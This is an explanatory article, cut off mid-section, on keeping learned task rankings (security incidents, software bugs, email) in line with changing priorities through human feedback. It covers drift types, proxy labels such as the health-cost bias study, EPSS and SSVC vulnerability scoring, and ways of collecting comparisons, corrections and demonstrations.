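# Keeping learned task rankings in line with changing priorities through human feedback

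## What a learned task ranking is and why it goes out of date

A learned task ranking is an order of work that a computer model produces. Organisations use one where people face more work items than they can finish, such as security alerts, software bugs, emails or customer cases. The model gives each item a numerical score, and people deal with the highest scores first. The ranking is learned because someone fitted the scoring to data or human judgements instead of writing the whole rule by hand. The idea goes back at least to the time of Outlook 2000. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) describes prototypes for that program that learned from a user's email how critical a new message was and showed the inbox in order of criticality.

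Any such ranking reflects what the people responsible want done first and how they trade one aim against another. These priorities change, sometimes overnight, but the scoring stays the same until people update it.

### More work than capacity

The order of tasks matters when a team can't finish them all soon. A software team with 200 open items and time for ten a week would need twenty weeks to finish them, even if nothing new came in. If ten new items each week score higher than some old item, the team never gets to the old one, even though nobody decided to drop it.

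Real queues behave this way. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work in which large organisations saw up to 232 security incidents a day and never resolved 51% of them. NIST, the US standards institute, had the same problem with its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add severity scores and other details to publicly reported software flaws. Submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse them all and began prioritising flaws that attackers are already exploiting and flaws in federal or critical software. It also dropped routine work on entries still waiting from before 1 March, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March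 2026 Vulnerabilities* reports. NIST wrote these criteria itself rather than having a model learn them, but it conceded, in a statement quoted by ITPro, that they may miss some high-impact flaws, and it asked users to email when they spot one.

Freitas and colleagues at Microsoft had experts go through the full incident queues of 1,000 customer organisations and pick out what deserved attention first. When incidents were sorted by time, on average 13.7% of the first ten were also among the experts' first ten, compared with 9.5% for a random order. Sorting by severity label reached 52.1%, and Microsoft's own ranking reached 92.8%. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, but the experts did not see the model's scores, and the gap between its ranking and the others is large.

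### From features to a sorted queue

A model needs a description of each item in numbers. These numbers are the features. Suppose the software team uses two, the customer revenue at stake and the security exposure, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (revenue weight × revenue) + (security weight × security exposure)

Fitting the weights to the team's past choices gives 1.0 for revenue and 0.2 for security. Item A, a hole in a login page that few customers use, has revenue 0.2 and security exposure 0.9, so it scores 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.38. Item B, a billing fault that annoys large customers, has revenue 0.8 and security exposure 0.1, so it scores 0.82 and comes first.

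The weights represent the priorities. With a weight of 1.0 on revenue and 0.2 on security exposure, a tenth of a point of revenue makes up for half a point of security exposure. This trade-off is the one that best fits what people did, even if nobody at the company ever stated it or thought of it.

Working systems use more features but often have the same basic structure. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes several hundred features, such as how much of a sender's mail the recipient reads. Gmail added up the weighted features and converted the sum into a probability that the user would act on the message, which served as an imperfect measure of importance. It used one set of weights for all users and a second set for how each user differed, because users disagree about what is important.

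Microsoft's ranking treats an incident as a collection of evidence: which detector fired, which attack technique it matched, and whether the affected machine is a critical one. Each piece of evidence adds more to the score the rarer it is across all customers' incidents and the more often it occurs in this one, though each repeat adds less than the last. Security researchers then adjust some of the weights by hand, mostly downwards, because a rare signal can be worthless. Because the score is a sum, the system can show an analyst which evidence put an incident near the top.

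### Ranking is not triage

Ranking items by priority is different from deciding whether each one is real. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a filter as a function that passes or suppresses each alert, whereas a ranking gives each alert a number, with the aim of covering as much of the threat as the analysts' hours allow.

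The two judgements can easily differ. Freitas and colleagues note that a genuine incident may deserve low priority if its impact is small compared with that of competing incidents. In the software team's queue, a misspelt menu label is a real bug, but fixing it can wait.

Freitas and colleagues use "triage" to mean deciding whether an alert is real, while Ndichu and colleagues also use it for ordering alerts. The narrower sense is more useful because the two tasks have different kinds of right answer. Investigation can often settle whether an alert came from an attack, but whether it should have come before another alert depends on what the organisation cares about. If managers change their priorities, a label of "should come first" may become wrong, while a label of "real attack" stays correct. Even so, Ndichu and colleagues found that most of the prioritisation studies they surveyed still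 report measures designed for classification, because the available datasets allow little else.

### Three kinds of change

Now suppose attackers break into the company, and the managers announce that security comes first, so they want A before B. The next morning the model still computes 0.38 for A and 0.82 for B.

Microsoft made a real announcement of this kind in May 2024, after a government review board reported on the Storm-0558 attack on the company. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, its chief executive, Nadella (2024), told all employees to choose security wherever it conflicted with another priority, in some cases ahead of new features or support for older systems. People can act on such a memo the same day, but a fitted weight keeps its value until someone refits or resets it.

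A goal change like this is only one way a ranking goes out of date. Ndichu and colleagues observe that a fixed scoring rule cannot adapt to new threats, a new organisational context or drift in analysts' preferences. The remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish three cases.

A ranking can go out of date when the facts about an item change. Suppose somebody publishes working attack code for the fault in item B, and the team raises B's security exposure from 0.1 to 0.9. Its score goes from 0.82 to 0.98. The weights were fine, and only the input was old. Microsoft's system handles this by recomputing an incident's score whenever a new alert is added to it, with a median delay of five seconds.

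A learned ranking can go out of date when the relation between its features and outcomes changes. For example, a team might measure revenue at stake by counting complaints from paying customers, because complaints used to come before cancellations. Then the company moves its customers to three-year contracts, and customers who complain stop leaving. The count is still accurate and the managers still want to protect revenue, but a complaint is now weaker evidence of a loss, so someone has to refit the weights on recent outcomes.

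A *goal change* occurs after the breach, when the managers want something else done first. Items A and B are the same as before, and complaints still predict cancellations just as well.

The standard terms for drift do not single out changes in goals. Here X is an item's features and Y is the label that the model learns to predict. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a change in the distribution of X virtual drift and a change in the probability of Y given X real drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) adds a stricter term, pure covariate drift, for when the distribution of X changes but the probability of Y given X does not. How a goal change is classified depends on what Y records. If Y is what people chose, a goal change appears as real drift once they choose differently. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning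 based hashing schemes* (2025) gives a reader's changed interest in news as its example of real drift. If Y is an event, such as a customer leaving, managers can change their goals without changing either distribution, and a drift detector would then find nothing.

Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey systems that learn to act from recent experience. They separate changes in reward or preference from changes in how the environment responds to actions, and point out that after a switch of goal, previously good behaviour becomes a wrong demonstration. They also distinguish announced changes from those an observer has to infer. The managers' announcement has a date, but preference drift, a gradual goal change that nobody announces, shows only in people's judgements.

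The line between a new relation and a goal change is blurry. Perhaps the managers still want revenue above all, and the breach merely taught them that security holes cost more revenue than they had thought. Nadella argued partly in this way when he tied Microsoft's success to its customers' trust. A model that predicts lost revenue could in principle learn that lesson from data, but slowly, because breaches are rare. Nadella told employees how to settle the trade-off without waiting for that data. An instruction like that is a goal change for anyone who maintains a ranking, whatever the reasoning behind it.

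### Why retraining does not fix a goal change

The usual response to a stale model is to retrain it by fitting its weights again on newer records. This works well when the relation between features and labels has changed and correct new labels are available. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) simulated streams of 20,000 examples with a change halfway through. On one stream where the rule linking features to labels changed, a model that never adapted reached 60.4% accuracy, while one that retrained on recent examples reached 86.2%. On another, retraining raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7%. Where only the inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%.

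These simple simulated streams make retraining look better than it would after a goal change, because they supply labels under the new rule from the moment of the change. An organisation has no labels under a new goal until people have made choices under it. When Oda held the labels back by 1,000 examples, the detector flagged the change 1,000 examples later.

Suppose that four weeks after the breach, the software team refits its weights on the past year's decisions. At ten a week, that is 520 decisions, 480 of them from before the breach. Even if the last 40 all put security first, 92% of the decisions reflect the old priorities. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) identifies the same weakness in methods that train language models on human preferences, because they assume that preferences do not change, which is less likely to hold the longer data collection runs.

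Shortening the archive wouldn't solve the problem, because people weren't choosing freely during those four weeks. They were working from the list, and they did B because it was ranked above A. In the records, people who follow an old ranking look just like people who still want the old order.

The other two changes are easier to handle. New facts don't require retraining, because the old decisions are still good evidence of how people weigh revenue against security. When a relation changes, customers keep providing new evidence by staying or leaving, even if nobody has noticed that complaints now predict this less well. Evidence of a goal change, however, has to come from people.

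Retraining more often doesn't help much either. Microsoft refits its incident ranking every day on the previous 30 days of incidents, but this only updates how rare each signal is. Under Freitas and colleagues' formula (with natural logarithms), a signal present in one incident per thousand has a rarity of about 6.9, which falls to 2.3 if the signal spreads to one in ten. A wave of similar attacks therefore lowers the weight of its own signals, unless the researchers' hand-set adjustments make up for it. If a customer decides to care more about that kind of attack, the ranking doesn't change. Microsoft has built and tested a way for customers to push particular signals up or down, but has not switched it on in the product.

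### A loop for keeping the order current

People therefore have to supply the missing information repeatedly. The five steps are stating the aim, ranking the tasks, collecting corrections, updating the model and testing the result.

Stating the aim is partly a matter of who has the authority to change it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) recommends that people explore alternative goals on a separate branch, compare the predicted consequences, and adopt a new goal only through the proper decision process, so that a preference someone voices in conversation does not silently redirect the work. A team can also treat an announced change as a cue to check its ranking closely. According to *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), shifts are more likely around known interventions, such as a policy change, so it makes sense to act on weaker evidence at those times.

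Even when properly authorised, an aim such as "security first" does not specify an exact weight, so it leaves most of the order open. With the revenue weight at 1.0, item A overtakes item B once the security weight passes 0.75. Security weights of 0.8 and 3 both satisfy the managers on this pair, but they can order the other 198 items very differently.

So the team ranks the queue with its best guess at the weights and lets people correct the result. A correction is any human input meant to change the order, such as dragging an item upwards, rating it or judging that one of two items should come first. A single judgement that A belongs above B rules out every security weight below three quarters of the revenue weight. The update turns many such judgements, some of which will contradict each other, into new weights.

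The test compares the new order with one that experts made without seeing the model's list, since experts who have seen it may agree with it for that reason alone. A mismatch can mean that the update went wrong, or that the managers, when they see actual items, do not want quite what they announced. In the second case, the team has to reconsider the aim.

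## Separating what the model predicts from what people decide

The software team's model gave security exposure a weight of 0.2, which combined how often security holes lead to break-ins with how much the team minded break-ins. A model can learn from records of past events how often holes lead to break-ins, but not how much the team minds them, which is a judgement. The first design choice is therefore whether to separate the two, so that the model predicts what will happen to an item and people state how much that would matter.

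A team that keeps them apart can compute

priority = predicted probability × stated value ÷ effort

The probability is the chance of harm if nobody deals with the item. The value is how bad that harm would be, in points that people choose. The effort is the working time the item needs.

Suppose the model gives item A, the hole in the login page, a 5% chance of leading to a break-in within a month, and item B, the billing fault, a 40% chance of driving away a large customer. The managers count a lost customer as 10 points and a break-in as 40. Leaving effort aside, A scores 0.05 × 40 = 2 and B scores 0.40 × 10 = 4, so B comes first. A would move ahead if a break-in counted for more than 80 points. After the breach the managers raise it to 120, so A scores 6 and comes first, although neither prediction has changed.

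Effort can reverse the order again. If A takes three days to fix and B takes one, A gets 2 points per day and B gets 4. Dividing by effort makes sense because one item has to wait while the other is fixed. If the risks build up evenly over time, doing A first leaves B's 4 points of risk open for three days, while doing B first leaves A's 6 points open for one day, which is half the total exposure. Effort doesn't affect the order when all items take about the same time, or when people decide that it shouldn't count, as a hospital might for a patient whose treatment takes a long time.

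The team can check the model's predictions by counting break-ins. If a hundred holes are each rated at 5%, about five should lead to break-ins. Counting can't show that 120 points is wrong, because that number reflects the managers' priorities, but they can change it as soon as they change their minds.

### When the predicted quantity hides a value

Someone still has to choose what the model predicts, and that choice can introduce a value judgment unnoticed. Developers often train on a proxy label, a recorded quantity such as clicks or cost used in place of importance, which nobody recorded. The best-documented case comes from American health care.

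Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places on these programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for other patients above the 55th.

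The software excluded race from its inputs. It predicted each patient's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients averaged $35,541 in costs and White patients $34,059. Yet at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in it. The scores therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though they predicted costs accurately.

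To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a list without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured illness by counting each patient's conditions, and no hospital enrolled patients this way.

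A second experiment is more useful to anyone designing a ranking because it changed only the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. All three looked respectable by the usual measures of accuracy, but they selected quite different people. Among patients ranked above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The cost model's top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, while the conditions model's top group accounted for 12.1% of costs and 14.8% of conditions.

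The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. With this label, the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

The programme exists partly to save money, and the researchers accept that predicting cost is a reasonable way to serve that aim. But whether the programme is for saving money or for treating illness is a question of purpose, and choosing a column of insurance data to predict settled that question without anyone having to state the answer. The count of conditions is also flawed, because patients who rarely see a doctor give doctors few chances to diagnose them. Neither label measures what the programme would achieve. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, much as the formula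 above assumes that fixing an item removes the whole risk.

Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

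### Actions as a substitute for importance

Cost is a proxy for a patient's condition. Other rankings use what people do as a proxy for what they find important. Gmail took this approach when it predicted whether users would act on a message.

In *Evaluating User Actions as a Proxy for Email Significance*, Alrashed, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with Outlook users. They showed people random messages from their own recent mail and asked how significant each had been when they first read it, on a five-point scale from insignificant to extremely significant. They collected 5,774 judgements from 118 people about personal mail and 560 from 24 people about work mail, then matched each judgement with logs of what the person had done with the message.

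Replies, a common stand-in for importance, predicted it poorly. The researchers measured how often a signal ranked a randomly chosen significant message above a randomly chosen less significant one, where guessing gives 50%. Replies reached 51% for personal mail. For work mail, they reached 55% when any grade above "insignificant" counted as significant, and 62% when only the top two grades did. About 30% of the participants had replied to none of the messages they judged, although they gave those messages different grades.

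Using more actions helped somewhat. The researchers gave each action a weight, summed the weights for each message and compared the resulting order with the users' grades. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.25 and 0.27. They also used these sums as labels to train a model that scores a message on arrival from features such as its sender. The model's ranking correlated with the grades at 0.27 for personal mail and 0.37 for work mail.

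These correlations are weak, and the averages hide how much people differ. On a separate measure of agreement, the predictor did acceptably for about a fifth of the work users and a tenth of the personal users. For around a third of the personal users, its ranking tended to be the reverse of their own. A likely reason is that the same action can mean different things. For example, the log records a read both when someone reads a notice that their flight has been rescheduled and when they read a shoe advertisement.

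Part of the mismatch comes from inconsistency in the grades themselves. When 101 of the participants saw the same messages several times, they did not always give the same grade. The average entropy, a measure of spread that is zero if every grade agrees, was 0.35 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for four grades of which one differs. The participants were therefore fairly consistent, but no proxy can match every grade when the same person grades the same message differently.

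### Two tools for software flaws

Security teams that decide which software flaws to patch first can see the split between prediction and value in two tools they already use.

According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Model*, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates each day the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a given software flaw in the next 30 days. According to the company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026), a team that instead patches every flaw with a severity of 7 or more out of 10 has to act on over half of all published flaws, most of which nobody will exploit. Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS and computes the scores, set the release of version 5 for 15 June 2026. By the company's own figures, version 5 covers more than 318,000 flaws, and on data from May, the measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above others rose from 0.514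 to 0.633, where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect order scores 1.

Version 5 also adjusts the probabilities to match observed rates more closely. Sorting by probability alone requires only the right order, but when a team multiplies probability by value, a probability twice as high as it should be raises an item's priority as much as doubling its value would. A new model version can also change priorities by itself. The EPSS score of one flaw rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June, according to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, and the date suggests that the new model caused the jump. The flaw's priority under the formula would have risen about eighteenfold without any change in what people wanted. A team that stores probability and value separately can see which one caused such a jump.

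EPSS gives a flaw the same score wherever it appears. If a hospital has a flaw on both the computer that controls its drug pumps and the screen that shows the canteen menu, the flaw gets the same score on each.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is meant to fill that gap. It is a decision tree in which people answer a few questions about a flaw, and each combination of answers leads to a course of action. *What is SSVC?*, from Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre, CERT/CC, gives the example of a company whose product includes a faulty library but never uses the faulty part. The company has little reason to hurry, while the library's supplier probably wants a patch as soon as possible. In the version promoted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, users considered whether attackers were exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much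 control they would gain. Users also judged how much the organisation's mission depended on the affected system and what harm the public might suffer.

In June 2026 CISA made a version of SSVC binding on federal agencies, without those last two judgements. Its directive, BOD 26-04 (CISA, 2026), requires agencies to patch according to four criteria: whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Exposure replaced the questions about mission and public well-being, as Verma and Hindman (2026) describe in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE*. If all four criteria indicate high risk, an agency has three days to patch and must also check whether attackers have already got in. Otherwise it has 14 days, 60 days or until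 the next system upgrade. Agencies had until 9 August to update their procedures and have until 7 December to start meeting the deadlines.

The new criteria are all matters of fact, so auditors can check the answers. The value judgement is now in the table that turns those answers into deadlines, and CISA made it once for every agency. A server that pays pensions and one that stores old newsletters get the same deadline if their four answers match. An agency can still patch the pension server first, because the directive sets latest dates and tells agencies to patch as quickly as possible, as Garrity of the security company VulnCheck notes. *Blueprint* (2026), guidance from a US national laboratory, still recommends that organisations be able to adapt SSVC to their own decisions and appetite for risk.

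Deadlines also leave much of the order undecided. Verma and Hindman point out that a team with 40 flaws due in three days still has to choose which to fix first. They work for Securin, which sells a ranking for this purpose, but the problem is real. Tenable, another security company, cites Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025.

Verma and Hindman describe one flaw in a public-facing IBM web server and another in the login system of Windows networks. Under the directive each can wait, but an attacker could use the first to get in and the second to spread. The danger of each depends on whether the other stays open, so the formula will also underrate the pair, because it multiplies probability by value one item at a time.

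### Ways to state a value

People can express what matters by assigning points to each harm, or by using a fixed rule, a quota or a written description. These methods differ in how easily others can see what was decided and change it.

A weight, such as 120 points for a break-in, is easy to find and quick to edit, but nobody can tell from the number which of 200 items will move. A team that uses weights should therefore translate them into trade-offs ("one break-in is as bad as twelve lost customers") and review the reordered list before adopting it.

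A fixed rule such as "legal deadlines first" is the easiest to check, because a single item in the wrong place proves a violation. CISA's directive works this way, using four questions with two answers each, so a person can read the entire policy in one table of sixteen combinations. But a fixed rule allows no trade-offs. Under "legal deadlines first", a routine filing due in six months goes ahead of a break-in in progress, and if legal work fills the week, the team does nothing else. Narrowing the rule to deadlines within five days prevents most of these absurd results, though every exception makes the policy longer and harder to read.

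With a quota, the software team might reserve three of its ten weekly places for security and let the model choose the best items within each category. The managers then don't have to say how many customers a break-in is worth. Anyone can check the quota by counting, and the effect of raising it from three to five is obvious. But the trade-off it implies varies from week to week. When there are few security flaws, a trivial one can take the third place while a serious billing fault waits. If four serious flaws turn up in the same week, the fourth has to wait even if the team is using another place to fix a misspelt menu. Quotas also tempt people to relabel their work, for example by arguing that a slow page is a security problem.

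A written rubric describes what each level of importance means. In the email study, a "very significant" message was one that the reader would want to deal with within the next hour or return to several times in a week. Anyone can read a rubric and object to it, and it can cover cases that no feature measures. But the effect of changing its wording is much harder to predict, because each reader has to interpret it. The participants who gave the same email different grades were using this rubric to judge their own mail.

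For a team whose priorities change often, I doubt any of these is enough alone. A workable arrangement combines a short fixed rule for true obligations, a small quota for any category that would otherwise never be chosen, and weights for everything else. A rubric can then define the points, so that two managers who both say "60" mean roughly the same level of harm.

### The case for learning the values

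People often don't know their values well enough to state them, though all of this assumes they do. If asked whether a break-in should count for 60 points or 120, the managers will probably guess, even though the difference decides whether A or B comes first. But they make such trade-offs every day when they pick one item over another, and a model could infer the weights from those choices. Records of behaviour are also plentiful. Alrashed and colleagues had logs covering 17 billion personal messages, but fewer than 6,000 personal grades, which they had to ask for.

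Their study allows a partial test because its weights for actions came from three sources. The researchers wrote one set, 40 hired workers supplied another, and a machine-learning model derived a third from the users' grades. On work mail, the model put the more significant message ahead 70% of the time when anything above "insignificant" counted, compared with 61% for the best stated weights. On personal mail, the researchers' own weights scored 66% and the model 64%. That comparison favors the stated weights somewhat, since the researchers reported their best cut-off on the same data, while the model was tested on messages outside its training data.

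The learned model lost its advantage over the stated weights for people who were absent from the training data. For these people, the rank correlation between the model's order and their own grades was 0.27 for personal mail and 0.18 for work mail, compared with 0.25 to 0.27 for the stated weights. Most of what the model had learned was specific to particular people. This is encouraging for a team with stable membership, but it gives little reason to buy a ranking fitted to other companies' choices.

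The test is indirect because these weights describe what an action reveals about a message, which is easier to check than how a manager trades off customers against security. The successful model also learned from people's explicit grades, which it needed to interpret their behaviour.

A deeper objection to treating behaviour as evidence of values is that people's choices also reflect habit, limited access and the order in which a list shows them their work. For example, a model that inferred a health system's values from its spending on patients would treat an illness as less important in a Black patient, which hardly anyone who ran the programme would have endorsed.

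Learned values are safer as a proposal that people can revise. Suppose fitting a model to the software team's past choices shows that the team treated one break-in as equal to four lost customers. The managers could not have produced that figure themselves, but they can decide it is too low and replace it with a higher one.

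## Collecting priority judgements from people

Before managers can replace a learned value with a better one, someone has to put their judgement into a form that a model can use. Managers might compare two items, grade one, drag one up the list, say that the ranking gives some reason too much weight, or restate the goal in words. They might also do the work in the order they think right while a program records it. A team learns different things about its priorities from these inputs, and some take far more of people's time than others.

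### Comparisons and ratings

In a pairwise comparison, a manager says which of two items should come first, without giving a number. If she puts the login hole (item A) before the billing fault (item B), she implies that a break-in counts for more than 80 points. That inference holds only if she accepts the model's predictions for both items. If she thinks attackers will find the hole sooner than the model predicts, her answer corrects the prediction, and the team can't tell that from the answer alone. It helps to show the predictions next to the items and let her dispute them separately.

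A plain comparison between two options yields at most one bit of information. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a paper on training simulated robots, point out that it shows neither how strongly someone prefers an option nor whether either option is any good. Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, give the example of a user who privately values three schedules at 0.1, 0.2 and 10. Comparisons will recover the order, but not how much better the third schedule is than the other two. One remedy is to ask for graded answers, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B". Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which graded answers outperformed plain ones.

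When people rate items, they see one at a time and place it on a fixed scale. Ratings can show that two items are both trivial, and a grade on a five-point scale carries up to 2.3 bits of information. It is unclear whether rating or comparing is easier for people. Dann and colleagues call comparisons one of the least burdensome ways to ask for feedback, while Kharyal and colleagues cite a study in which people found rating less effort. Neither claim is based on people sorting a work queue.

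Raters adjust their standards over time, so an item rated "urgent" last month may be rated "important" this month even though priorities haven't changed. A team that monitors ratings for preference drift could mistake this for a change in goals. Ratings also produce ties. If reviewers mark 30 of the software team's 200 items "urgent" and the team has time for ten, the team can't tell from the ratings which ten to do. A sensible approach is to use ratings for a rough sort and comparisons for the items near the cut-off.

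### Corrections on the list itself

People reorder items as they work, so collecting these moves takes almost no extra effort. If a developer drags a bug from place 40 to place 3, the move implies that it should come before the 37 bugs it passed. But she probably looked at only a few of those, and may have meant only that the bug should be fixed this week. The move also doesn't show why she made it. A customer may have just phoned about that bug, or she may think the ranking neglects a whole class of bugs. Asking for a one-line reason at the time takes a few seconds and prevents the model from treating news about one bug as a change of policy.

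Where a ranking shows its reasons, people can also mark a reason as more or less important, an option Microsoft tested for its incident ranking. One mark can reorder many items, which makes this kind of feedback efficient but risky. An analyst who is tired of a noisy detector may mark it as less important and so lower incidents they have never seen, including a real attack. The system should list the items that will move before it applies the change.

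People are better at saying which reasons matter than how much each matters. Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, cite earlier findings that experts readily describe the features behind their decisions but have more trouble explaining how they reason about them. A mark of "too much weight" is therefore more believable than one of "reduce by 30%".

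Restating the goal in words takes a minute and can introduce an aim that no feature measures yet. But a statement such as "security comes first" usually assumes that other things are equal, which is rarely true of the items in a queue. Preferences can also be conditional. Gombolay and colleagues describe a standard example from this research, in which a dinner guest wants red wine with steak but white wine with chicken. Managers may likewise want security first except in the week before a release, and they may not think of the exception until they see a list ranked without it.

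Longer questionnaires don't necessarily solve this. PTIME, an assistant for arranging meetings, used extensive questionnaires about people's scheduling preferences. Gombolay and colleagues report that after about a decade of work on the system, users accepted 60% of its suggestions. The questionnaires may not have caused the low acceptance rate, but the result gives little reason to expect a thorough initial interview to be enough.

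### Learning from the order in which experts work

Experts can also demonstrate an order by working through a set of tasks. Gombolay and colleagues call their version apprenticeship scheduling because the program observes an expert as an apprentice would.

Each time the expert starts a task, the program records the features of every available task and compares the chosen task with each of the others. Suppose a developer picks item A (revenue 0.2, security exposure 0.9) over item B (revenue 0.8, security exposure 0.1) and item C, a spelling mistake in a menu (revenue 0.1, security exposure 0). The program subtracts B's features from A's to get −0.6 for revenue and +0.8 for security, and labels this difference "chosen". Subtracting C's features gives +0.1 and +0.9, with the same label. The program also stores both differences with the signs reversed and the label "not chosen". It records no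 comparison between B and C, because the developer's choice doesn't show which she would have done second.

Facts about the whole situation, such as how many workers are idle, are the same for every task, so subtraction would cancel them out. The program instead attaches them unchanged to each comparison, which lets it learn that experts follow different rules on quiet and busy days.

A classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, then learns from these differences to predict which of two tasks an expert would do first. To choose the next task, the program compares each available task with all the others and picks the one most often predicted to come first. A second classifier determines whether to start that task now or wait.

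With this method, a team that picks ten items in turn from a list of 200 produces 1,945 comparisons. These are far from independent, since they all come from ten choices.

Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial expert that followed known rules to assign 20 tasks to two workers. After tuning, the program trained on five perfect schedules averaged at least 90% accuracy, both on when to act and on when to wait. It did as well when trained on 15 schedules in which the expert picked a random wrong task 20% of the time.

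The second test used a training game in which players protect a ship from missiles by placing decoys. The program learned from 15 games in which a player had stopped every missile, and then played a sixteenth scenario. Over all 16 scenarios it averaged 87,540 points, against 74,728 for the human players, and it beat the human average in 12. That is impressive for so little data, but the program learned only from winning games and was compared with the average player. A bug queue has no score like the game's to show which demonstrations deserve copying, so someone has to decide whose order to treat as the example.

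The third test is closest to a work queue. On a labour ward, a resource nurse decides which patient goes to which room and which nurse looks after her. Seven of these nurses played a realistic simulation for two and a half hours and made more than 3,000 decisions. Fifteen other nurses then played two rounds with advice from the trained program, getting its top choices in one round and its bottom choices in the other. They accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones.

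The rejections show that the nurses weren't just accepting whatever the program proposed. Still, the bad advice came from the bottom of the program's ranking, and some of it was impossible to carry out, like putting a patient in an occupied bed. The experiment shows that the program could tell good choices from terrible ones, but ordering a queue involves the harder problem of telling the tenth most important item from the eleventh.

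Some of the good advice was rejected because the program sometimes sent heart patients to rooms without cardiac monitors. Only one room on the ward had monitors, which the researchers didn't know until they talked to the nurses. More demonstrations wouldn't have fixed the problem, because the program had no feature for the monitors.

### When people see only the top of the list

Apprenticeship scheduling assumes that the expert considered the tasks she didn't choose. That is reasonable for a nurse who can see the whole ward on one screen. But a developer with 200 bugs reads the first few and starts on one, so most of the comparisons recorded from her choice involve bugs she never saw. A more cautious program would compare her choice only with the bugs she passed over to reach it. If she skipped the first three and took the fourth, it would record that the fourth ranks above those three and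 record nothing about the rest of the list.

The same problem affects passive signals such as opening an item. These signals take none of people's time and accumulate by the thousand, but people open items near the top partly because they are near the top, an effect called position bias. A model trained on raw counts of openings will therefore tend to reinforce its own previous ranking.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proposed a correction for position bias in search engines in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2017). It assumes that a person opens an item only if they look at its position and then find the item worth opening. The chance that they look at a position is its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting divides each opening by the propensity of its position, so an opening far down the list counts for more.

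Suppose the software team's list shows a billing fault in first place and a security fault in tenth place on each of 100 days. People look at first place on 90% of days and at tenth place on 20%. They open the billing faults 45 times and the security faults 15 times, so billing leads three to one in the raw counts. Dividing each count by its propensity, the probability that people looked at that place, gives 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 for billing and 15 ÷ 0.2 = 75 for security. If people had looked at every item, they would have opened the security faults more often.

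One way to estimate the propensities is to swap items at random and compare how often people open them in each position. If people open 45 of every hundred billing faults shown in first place but only 10 of every hundred shown in tenth, they look at first place about four and a half times as often as tenth. Such swaps do little harm in a search engine, but a security team would be unwise to move a serious incident to tenth place, so it can limit the swaps to items that are unlikely to be urgent.

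The correction makes rare signals noisy. In the example, each opening in tenth place counts as five, so three accidental clicks would add 15 to the security total. At a position that people look at 1% of the time, one click counts as a hundred. Items that nobody ever sees get no clicks to correct, so the team has to show people some of them deliberately.

A deeper problem is that the method assumes position affects only whether people look at an item. At work, staff may open the first item because their manager told them to start at the top, or because they trust the ranking and assume the first item matters. Reweighting can't remove either effect. Even a perfectly corrected count of openings measures only what people found worth opening, which can be a poor guide to importance, as the Outlook study showed for replies.

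### Asking questions while scheduling

Direct questions avoid some of these problems, because the person has to look at both options. Dann and colleagues built a scheduler called pref-MCTS that alternates between planning and asking such questions. MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible continuations of a plan and concentrates on those that score well.

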